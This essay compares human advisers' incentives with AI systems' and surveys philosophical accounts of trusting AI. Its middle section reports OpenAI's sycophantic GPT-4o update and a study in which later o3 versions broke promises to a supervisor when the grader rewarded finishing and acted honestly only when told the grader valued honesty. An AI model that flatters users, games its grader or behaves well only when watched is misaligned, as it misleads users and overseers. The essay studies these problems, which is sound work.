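Economists have studied this problem since Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime and punishment. In a simple model, an adviser who cares only about money avoids giving bad advice if

chance of being caught × penalty > gain from the bad advice.

Suppose a financial adviser earns a commission of 2,000 dollars by selling a client an unsuitable fund. She would lose 50,000 dollars if caught, but the chance of that is only 2%. Her expected loss is therefore 0.02 × 50,000 = 1,000 dollars, which is half her commission, so the stake does not protect the client. A client who knew only about the 50,000 dollars would feel safer than he was. To deter the adviser, the chance of being caught would have to exceed 4%, or the penalty would have to exceed 100,000 dollars.

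The chance of being caught is often low because bad advice can look like bad luck. A sensible investment can lose money, and a patient can get worse after an operation that was the right choice. But an adviser can feel guilty about the sale even if she is never caught. If she would give up more than 1,000 dollars to avoid that guilt, then the guilt and the expected penalty together outweigh the commission. However, clients can't see how strong her conscience is, and she won't feel guilty if she has persuaded herself that the fund is a good one.

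Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, examined the records of all of the roughly 1.2 million financial advisers registered in the United States between 2005 and 2015. They counted criminal and regulatory offences, and disputes that ended in the customer's favour. About 7% of advisers had such a record, and at some of the largest firms more than 15% did. The median settlement was 40,000 dollars.

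About half of the advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. That left roughly 72 of every 100 advisers with new misconduct still in the business (about 50 who kept their jobs and 22 who soon returned). Those who returned usually went to firms that paid less, so they did not escape punishment entirely. Even so, advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

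Clients could avoid many of the worst advisers by checking these records, which are public. Egan and colleagues suggest that some clients don't know the records exist or can't interpret them. Misconduct was more common at firms that serve ordinary investors, and in counties with older and less educated populations. The threat of losing customers therefore seems to best protect clients who can find and interpret the records.

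The figures don't show how advisers would behave with nothing to lose, which might be much worse. They also leave out bad advice that breaks no rule. Egan and colleagues cite other researchers who argue that advisers steer clients towards worse products without committing misconduct. If selling the unsuitable fund is legal, the adviser in the example keeps her 2,000 dollars and risks no penalty.

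### When a stake makes advice worse

A surgeon who orders an unnecessary scan usually pays nothing for it, but if she skips a scan and something goes wrong, the patient may sue. Suppose a scan costs 600 dollars and its average benefit to the patient is worth 200 dollars. If ordering it reduces the surgeon's expected losses from lawsuits by 50 dollars, she is better off ordering it, even though it costs 400 dollars more than it is worth to the patient.

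This is called defensive medicine. It is hard to measure because there are few places where some patients can sue and similar patients cannot (NBER, *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued*, 2018). Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied one such place, the US military health system. Soldiers on active duty cannot sue over negligent care at a military hospital, but their family members can, and so can soldiers treated at civilian hospitals. Some military hospitals also closed, which changed where patients went for reasons unrelated to their health.

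Frakes and Gruber found suggestive evidence that spending on hospital stays was 5% lower when patients could not sue their military doctors, with no measurable harm to the patients. Much of the difference seems to come from fewer diagnostic tests, according to *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, an interview about the study. The saving is modest, and the study could have missed rare harms. Still, the result weakens the case that fear of lawsuits keeps medical advice good, because care did not get measurably worse without it. The doctors still had careers and consciences to consider, so the study tests only the effect of legal liability.

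In *Too much medicine*, Fritz and Holton (2018) argue that a patient who trusts a doctor gives the doctor some discretion, and that more trust would lead to fewer unnecessary tests and treatments. If they are right, a patient who relies on the threat of a lawsuit to keep her surgeon honest may get advice that protects the surgeon.

### What the company has to lose and to gain

An AI system has no money or career to lose, but the company that sells it can lose lawsuits and customers. How much the company risks in court depends on the rules about who pays for harm and on how many people use the system. With enough users, a company can have much more at stake than a single human adviser.

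Suppose 100 separate advisers each sell one client the unsuitable fund. Together they gain 200,000 dollars and can expect to lose 100,000. Now suppose one company's AI system sells the fund to the same 100 clients, and each client independently has a 2% chance of discovering the problem. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If that discovery leads investigators to the other 99, the company has to pay 50,000 dollars for each of the 100 clients, or 5 million. Its expected loss is then about 4.3 million dollars, more than twenty times its gain.

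This works only if investigators recognise the first case as part of a pattern and the company has to pay for every client. If each client loses too little to complain, or the sales are legal, having more clients just increases the company's profit.

In his essay *AI and Trust* (Schneier on Security, 2023), the computer security expert Bruce Schneier predicts that companies will exploit their customers' trust in AI. He calls many online services "double agents" because they seem to work for the user while also working for their owners. Search engines put paid links at the top, and online shops give better places to sellers who pay. A chatbot might likewise recommend a hotel because the hotel paid the chatbot's owner. Schneier thinks this would be harder to notice in a conversation, since people tend to treat something that talks like a friend as a friend. He doesn't document any chatbot that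 took such payments, but the owner has the same motive as the financial adviser who earns a commission.

Schneier proposes transparency laws and a fiduciary duty, the legal duty of doctors and lawyers to act in their clients' interests. He also wants public bodies or non-profit groups to build AI models that are accountable to the public. A fiduciary duty would at least make clear that secret commissions are wrong. But Egan and colleagues found similar patterns of misconduct among financial advisers who already had this duty, and they doubt that it is enough to deal with the problem. A public model would remove the sales motive, but a government has its own interests, for example when its model advises people about claiming benefits.

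Competition protects users only if they leave when the advice is bad. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people decided how much to donate after talking to an AI chatbot, another person or nobody. They rated the AI advisers more sycophantic than the human ones, meaning readier to flatter and agree, but also more trustworthy, rational and convincing. The AI advisers had shared more facts and justified their recommendations more often, so the higher ratings may have been partly deserved. Donations did not differ between the groups, so there is no sign that flattery misled anyone. Still, a company that competed on such ratings would have little reason to make its chatbot less flattering.

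### What training rewards

What the company has to lose can affect the advice only through how people build and run the system. An especially important stage of training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, people or programs score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores influence the model's advice much as pay and penalties influence a person's. But the model gets its scores during training, and nothing happens to it if a patient later follows its advice and ends up worse off. A user's protection therefore depends on which answers scored well.

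In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after everyone had received it. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery.

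An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone wanting a flattering model. Suppose a patient tells a chatbot that she has decided to have back surgery. A candid answer, which suggests waiting, scores 0.8 for correctness and gets a thumbs-up 50% of the time. An answer that congratulates her scores 0.6 and gets a thumbs-up 90% of the time. If w is the weight that training gives to the thumbs-up rate, the total scores are:

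- Candid answer: 0.8 + 0.5w
- Flattering answer: 0.6 + 0.9w

The flattering answer wins as soon as w is greater than 0.5.

OpenAI's checks before the launch did not catch the problem. The update did well in standard tests, and the users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and went ahead, which it later called "the wrong call". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It acted quickly once the problem was obvious, so a company's interest in its product can protect users to some extent. But the same interest in pleasing users had favoured the launch, and milder flattery might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

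Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that sycophantic models may exploit quirks of the people who rate their answers instead of giving better answers. When the rater is a program, usually called a grader, a model might learn to produce whatever the grader rewards, even where this differs from what users or developers want. Such reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior.

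Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found a way to separate the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

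They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one run of reinforcement learning:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version kept its promise 91% of the time when its documents said that the grader valued honesty. Someone who saw only that result would have thought it very honest. The later version resembles Pritchard's slapdash tax adviser, who does good work because his boss audits it. A similar trend appeared in tests of coding style, where the choice between two styles was morally neutral.

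These versions of o3 had no safety training and were not released products, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a chatbot on the market would break a promise. The change between the versions is more worrying, because it suggests that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to what its grader rewards. A hospital could test such a system, get excellent results and still not know how it would advise patients when nothing suggested a grader was involved.

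### Can an adviser with nothing to lose be more impartial?

Some people see the lack of a stake as an advantage. An AI system earns no commission and doesn't worry about lawsuits, so it seems to have no reason to recommend an unsuitable fund or an unnecessary scan. The evidence on financial advisers and defensive medicine makes this view appealing, since what the advisers and doctors stood to gain or lose made their advice worse.

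But a system without interests of its own can still serve someone else's. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, points out that people choose an AI system's goals, its training data and which errors to accept. For example, a bank may build a system that avoids bad loans by also rejecting some people who would have repaid. The software gains nothing from this, but it applies the bank's preference to every applicant, whereas a human loan officer might have made exceptions.

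Interests can also bias an AI system's advice through its training data, even if its developers don't intend it. Suppose a hospital trains a system to imitate surgeons' past recommendations. If those surgeons recommended surgery too often because they earned more by operating, the system will too. Training it on how patients fared would help, but the hospital would need good evidence of how they would have fared without surgery.

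An AI adviser could therefore be more impartial than a person if its makers earned the same whatever it recommended, and if its training rewarded good results for the people it advised instead of their approval or a grader's. The examples it learned from would also have to be free of other advisers' interests. Few users can check any of this, so someone with no share in the profits would have to check it for them.

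For one simple part of the check, an auditor could give the system 1,000 cases twice, changing only which of two equally good treatments earns the hospital more. If the recommendation switched to the more profitable treatment in 40 cases, and repeating the same cases unchanged produced almost no switches, about 4% of patients would be getting advice that depended on the hospital's income. The auditor would have to make the cases look like ordinary ones, since a reward-seeking system might behave better in an obvious test. This test would reveal a bias towards profitable treatments but not a tendency to flatter, which needs a different test, such as changing what the patient says she hopes to hear.

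Susienka argues that even if an AI system were accurate and unbiased, someone who is sentenced to life in prison, or whose insurer refuses to pay for a life-saving treatment, would deserve a decision from a person who appreciates what it means for their life. Susienka calls this "bearing the moral weight" and regards it as part of respecting people's dignity. The argument is about decisions that people in authority make for others, so it applies less clearly to the patient with the narrowed spine, who decides about the operation herself. It is also no reason for her to think a surgeon's advice is more accurate than an AI system's, because a person can appreciate what a decision means and still get it wrong.

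## Can an AI be trusted, or only relied on?

Suppose the patient with the narrowed spine looks at the AI system's record, thinks about what she wants, and follows its advice. Some philosophers would say she trusts the system, while others would say she only relies on it, because nobody can trust a machine. They disagree partly about what "trust" means, but also about how long she should keep checking the system and whom she can blame if things go wrong.

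### The case for "reliable AI"

The European Commission's expert group wanted AI technology itself to be trustworthy, as well as the people and organisations behind it. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that the technology cannot be trustworthy. He starts with three conditions shared by the main accounts of trust: the person who trusts is confident that another will do something, believes the other is competent to do it, and will suffer if it goes wrong. A patient can meet all three conditions when relying on an AI system.

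Accounts of trust differ in what they require of the trusted party. Rational accounts such as Gambetta's ignore motives, affective accounts such as Baier's require goodwill, and normative accounts require someone whom others can hold responsible. An AI system feels nothing for the patient and cannot bear responsibility, so it cannot be trusted under the affective or normative accounts. It can be under the rational ones, but Ryan thinks these describe only reliance, so he wants people to speak of "reliable AI".

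He supports this with an example from Herman Tavani, who imagines rushing his wife to hospital in a self-driving car whose robot chauffeur will not go through a red light. Tavani would feel let down, but he admits it would be unfair to say the robot had betrayed him, since its code left it no choice. Ryan also borrows the philosopher Onora O'Neill's point that people can trust beyond what the record supports, as when two sides sign a peace treaty although both have broken their word before. This shows that trust doesn't require a good record, but a defender of the rational account can still hold that someone who goes by the record is trusting.

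Al (2023), in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, gives a reason to require more than a good record. Trust helps people cope with their dependence on others because those others can respond to it. If the patient tells her surgeon, "I'm counting on you," the surgeon may take more care. Al argues that animals and institutions can also respond to trust, but that narrow AI systems, which do one kind of task, cannot. This fits a system that reads only scans and records. A chatbot is a harder case. It may give a more careful answer if a user writes that she is counting on it, but her words may have changed the output without creating anything like a sense of obligation.

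Bryson, in *AI & Global Governance*, defines trust as a relationship between peers, so by her definition nobody can trust AI. This seems too narrow, since small children trust their parents. She argues more persuasively that nobody should need to trust an AI system, because engineers can test it, keep records of how they built it, and establish how likely it is to do its task. She points out that after each fatal crash of a driverless car, the world learned within a week what the car had perceived and why it acted as it did. Few AI systems have such good records, though, and a record of what a large neural network computed may not reveal why it gave a piece of advice. Patients will often have to depend on systems that nobody understands as well as Bryson would like.

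The philosopher Thomas Metzinger helped to write the European guidelines as a member of the 52-person expert group. In an article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He was not proud of the guidelines but considered them the best in the world. A later article on the Commission's plans, Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, makes the same objection while praising the emphasis on trustworthiness as "ethically laudable". It adds that a government or company could use a robust, reliable and largely transparent system for bad purposes. The same problem applies to "reliable AI", since a system can reliably do what its owner wants and still harm the people it is used on.

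### Does the word protect companies?

The sceptics also worry that talk of trusting machines will mislead people about who is responsible. Al fears people will think that developers share responsibility with their systems or have none. *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (2022) similarly warns that the phrase may lead people to assign responsibility to things that cannot bear it. Ryan imagines a carmaker that blames a crash on the car's decisions. If the law accepted that excuse, the company could sacrifice safety to bring cars to market faster.

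Bryson argues that legal penalties deter people because people suffer when they lose money, status or freedom, and that nobody can build an AI system that such losses would deter in the same way. If the law treated AI systems as persons, she says, they would be "the ultimate shell company", which dishonest owners could use to escape their obligations.

Air Canada tried a similar excuse with its chatbot, and the tribunal rejected it without having to decide whether Jake Moffatt had trusted the chatbot or relied on it. Some evidence also suggests that people separate trust from responsibility. In research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, people willing to judge AI by its trustworthiness were no more likely to hold it fully morally responsible. The danger is real if a court or legislature accepts the excuse, but using the word "trust" need not lead to that.

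### Trust as no longer questioning or checking

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen thinks people can trust things that are not people. In his view, people trust something when they rely on it without questioning whether it will do what they expect, and they tend to dismiss doubts about it. A climber can trust her rope in this way, and someone looking up an address can trust a search engine. Nguyen thinks people need this attitude because nobody could get much done while questioning everything they depend on. It also makes them vulnerable, since they may not notice when something stops deserving their trust.

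The best objection to Nguyen's account comes from Baier's example of Kant's neighbours, who set their clocks by his walks. If they do this without thinking about it, Nguyen's account implies that they trust him, but Baier used them to illustrate reliance without trust. Nguyen's definition also seems to exclude some real trust. Emma Gordon has described cases in which people appear to trust someone while still checking on them. For instance, parents might trust a new babysitter and still phone home once during the evening.

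Ferrario and Loi, in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, focus on checking, which they call monitoring. A doctor monitors an AI system when she discusses its output with colleagues, for example, or looks for errors in it. Roughly, she trusts the system if she relies on it with little or no monitoring. They distinguish four kinds of doctor:

| | Checks little | Checks a lot |
|---|---|---|
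| **Has good grounds to think the system reliable** | Has often used it and knows its typical errors | Finds it useful but watches for mistakes |
| **Has no good grounds** | Has heard praise from colleagues or likes the software | Has just started and never used it |

Only the doctor at the top left has the kind of trust that Ferrario and Loi want explanations to support, provided she checks little because she has good grounds for doing so. If she checks little because she lacks the time or the hospital forbids checking, her behaviour is not evidence of this trust.

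They conclude that explanations do little for a doctor's justified trust in the system itself. A doctor who examines an explanation of each output is monitoring the system, so she trusts it less, in their sense, than a doctor who doesn't. But her monitoring can give patients a reason to trust her and the system as a pair, so patients may need a doctor who does not trust the system completely.

However, people often check for reasons other than a lack of trust. Nurses count the swabs after an operation because the hospital requires it, even if they think highly of the surgeon. Ferrario and Loi can answer that when checking is required or forbidden, whether someone checks is not evidence of how much they trust. But then nobody can tell how much a doctor trusts a system just by watching her.

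Ferrario's later paper, *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives up the idea that trust is reliance plus something else. He treats reliance as the basic relation and trust as a measurable property of it, so whenever people rely on something, they also trust it to some degree. In his example, a lung specialist named Bob uses an AI system to look for COVID-19 in X-rays. Bob and his colleagues all follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. But Bob also studies the technical documentation, interrupts other doctors for second opinions, and has an engineer build him a special interface. His colleagues get equally good results with far less effort, so they trust the system more.

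On this account, trust grows when people check a system less, or when they become more confident in it and so expect to gain more from using it. Researchers can measure checking by recording how long doctors spend on it, which is easier than measuring a belief in goodwill. Ferrario wants people to rely on a system because of what it can do, so he does not recommend checking less for its own sake.

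A drawback of Ferrario's account is that it counts any reliance as some trust. A thief who plans a burglary around a homeowner's habits would trust the homeowner, and may trust him more than a nervous patient trusts her doctor. Ferrario expects some scholars to keep modelling trust in AI on trust between people, and acknowledges that nobody has yet systematically tested the mathematical version of his account.

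### Obligations without blame

In *Trustworthy AI*, Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion (2024) keep the link between trust and obligation but do not require moral responsibility. They hold that something is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to meet its obligations, and that anything with a function has obligations of a kind. A heart ought to pump blood, although nobody would blame it for failing. In the same sense, a car's navigation system ought to find an accurate route when it is working normally.

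Fei Song objects to the idea of trusting AI because it implies that AI could betray us. Kelp and Simion, drawing on Hawley, reply that trust differs from reliance because it involves a right to expect something, not just grounds to predict it. They argue that people have this right towards a machine with a function. If so, an AI system can betray people. This stretches the meaning of "betray" considerably, because people usually resent a betrayal, and it makes little sense to resent a navigation system.

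J. Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup raise a more serious problem. Suppose the function of YouTube's recommendation system is to keep people watching, and it does this perfectly by promoting conspiracy theories. It would then seem perfectly trustworthy. Kelp and Simion accept that it is trustworthy at keeping people watching, just as someone can be a trustworthy gang member by promptly carrying out a killing the boss ordered. This reply is consistent, but it makes "trustworthy" much less useful to a patient. The spine system could be trustworthy in this sense and still give her terrible advice if a company had designed it to keep operating theatres full.

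Kelp and Simion also argue that people need a concept of trust that applies to AI. Some systems are better than doctors at diagnosing certain cancers, and patients who don't trust these systems may refuse to rely on them. But a hospital can meet that need by showing patients how well these systems perform, whether or not it uses the word "trust".

### Trusting people through the machine

Philip Nickel's account lies between the two camps. In his view, a patient trusts a diagnostic system if she is willing to leave something important to its discretion because she expects it to do the job and thinks it ought to. She trusts the system itself, but the moral demands that come with trust apply to its designers, who are to blame if it fails.

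Critics can reply that if she would feel betrayed by the designers, she trusted them and not the system. In Ryan's account of shopping on eBay, users rely on the website and its algorithms to work, and trust the company and its staff to deal with fraud. This makes it clear who has to answer for a failure. But honest and careful people can build a system that is often wrong, so a patient needs more than trust in its makers to decide whether to follow its advice.

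Song proposes trusting the whole network of people and machines, provided the people have goodwill and the machines are reliable. Kelp and Simion object that a network can meet both conditions and still treat a group unjustly. For example, a hospital might offer appointments only on weekday mornings because its well-meaning managers never thought of patients who would lose a day's pay. Even if the hospital's software booked every appointment correctly, these patients would have good reason not to trust the hospital to look after them.

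### The language of distrust

The philosopher Juri Viehoff points out that if machines are not the kind of thing people can trust, people cannot distrust them either. On that view, a patient who said she distrusted the hospital's system would be making the same mistake as one who said she trusted it. A company could tell her that she could only ever have relied on it. Viehoff thinks people need to be able to express distrust, especially of technology that is hard to understand and comes from large companies whose aims may differ from theirs. Openly distrusting a product may also push its designers to meet higher standards.

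Sceptics can answer that the patient can still call the system unreliable and distrust the company, which is often enough. But suppose the system recommends the more profitable treatment whenever two options are equally good for the patient, because it learned to do so from surgeons' past decisions. The system is not unreliable, since patients do as well as they otherwise would. The company may not deserve distrust either, if it took reasonable care and could not have known. "I distrust this system" expresses the patient's suspicion better than either alternative, although she could also call the system biased.

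Viehoff doesn't think this settles the matter. He sees no clear reason to prefer either the sceptics' concept of trust or Nguyen's, provided everyone knows which one they are using. The danger is that people might call a machine trustworthy in the thin sense and then, without noticing, expect goodwill from it. He suspects it would be worse to lose the ability to talk about distrust, but admits the effects of changing how people use a word are hard to predict.

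### Has trust ever required transparency?

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues that opacity does not prevent trust. People trust each other without seeing into each other's minds, so trust, he writes, "does not demand transparency, and arguably never has". This is a good reply to the claim that trust always requires understanding, but it gives less support to trust in machines because, as the discussion of double standards showed, people can often guess how someone with a similar mind will behave.

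Wood also thinks it is a mistake to ask whether a system is trustworthy without saying in what respect. He uses Malle and Ullman's distinction between performance trust, which concerns whether something is capable and reliable, and moral trust, which concerns whether it is sincere and ethical. A weapon that reliably finds and hits enemy vehicles but takes no account of nearby civilians deserves more performance trust than one that hits fewer vehicles because its designers made it hold back when civilians are at risk. The second weapon deserves more moral trust. Wood argues that an opaque system could earn trust for being capable, reliable and even ethical if it did well in enough tests, though he allows that "ethical" is an awkward word for a machine.

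Wood proposes that professionals in war and medicine think of themselves as handlers of AI systems, like dog handlers. A handler doesn't know what goes on in a dog's head, but she learns its habits, senses when it may misbehave, and remains responsible for letting it off the leash. This kind of trust depends more on familiarity than on technical knowledge. Wood notes that owners often trust their pets more than an animal psychologist would.

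He also concedes that owners are not always as good at predicting what their pets will do. Familiarity can therefore increase trust without making it more accurate, so a doctor who feels she knows a system may be wrong about it. If a handler is responsible for whatever the system does, she could also be blamed for errors she had no chance of catching.

### What the patient should do

The accounts give different answers to whether the patient can trust the hospital's system, and they draw her attention to different facts.

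| Account | Can she trust the system? | What she most needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan, Al and Bryson | No, she can only rely on it | How often it is right and who answers for it |
| Nickel | Yes, by leaving the judgement to it | How often it is right and who answers for it |
| Kelp and Simion | Yes, if it does what it is for | What it is for |
| Nguyen | Yes, by no longer questioning it | Whether she can afford to stop questioning |
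| Ferrario and Loi | Yes, by relying on it without checking | Whether there are good grounds for not checking |
| Ferrario | Yes, to some degree, once she relies on it | How much checking is worth the effort |
| Wood | Yes, at least as far as its performance goes | Whether her surgeon knows the system well |

Ryan and Nickel disagree mostly about words. Both would have her check the same record and hold the same people to account, and Ryan accepts that she can rely on a system she cannot trust. Neither gives her a reason to refuse good advice just because it comes from a machine. Kelp and Simion would agree with them in practice as long as the system's function is to recommend what is best for the patient. If it has some other function, their account at least gives her a reason to find out what it is.

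When to stop checking matters more. Suppose the system is wrong in 5 of 100 cases, and a second opinion would catch two of these errors without overturning any good advice. A second opinion that takes a day of the patient's time is worth getting if following wrong advice would be worse for her than losing 50 days (0.02 × 50 = 1). A needless back operation could easily be that bad, but a useless acne cream would not be, so she could skip the second opinion if an equally accurate system advised her on acne.

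On Nguyen's account, and on Ferrario and Loi's, she should therefore not trust the spine system yet, though she may end up following its advice. She could trust the equally accurate system for acne, so the reason is not a fault in the spine system. Kelp and Simion could call both systems trustworthy and still tell her to get the second opinion. All of them can agree on that advice, but the word "trust" may mislead her about what to do.

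Wood's advice is mainly for the patient's surgeon, who may have seen the system handle hundreds of cases, whereas the patient will probably use it once. The advice gives the patient a reason to prefer a surgeon who has worked with this version for some time and can say when she overruled it and how those patients fared.

If a hospital leaflet told patients that they could trust its AI system, some might think the system is usually right, others that they don't need a second opinion, and others that the hospital will answer for any mistakes. The hospital could avoid this confusion by leaving out the word "trust" and printing the system's error rate, advice on when to get a second opinion, and the name of the person to contact if something goes wrong.
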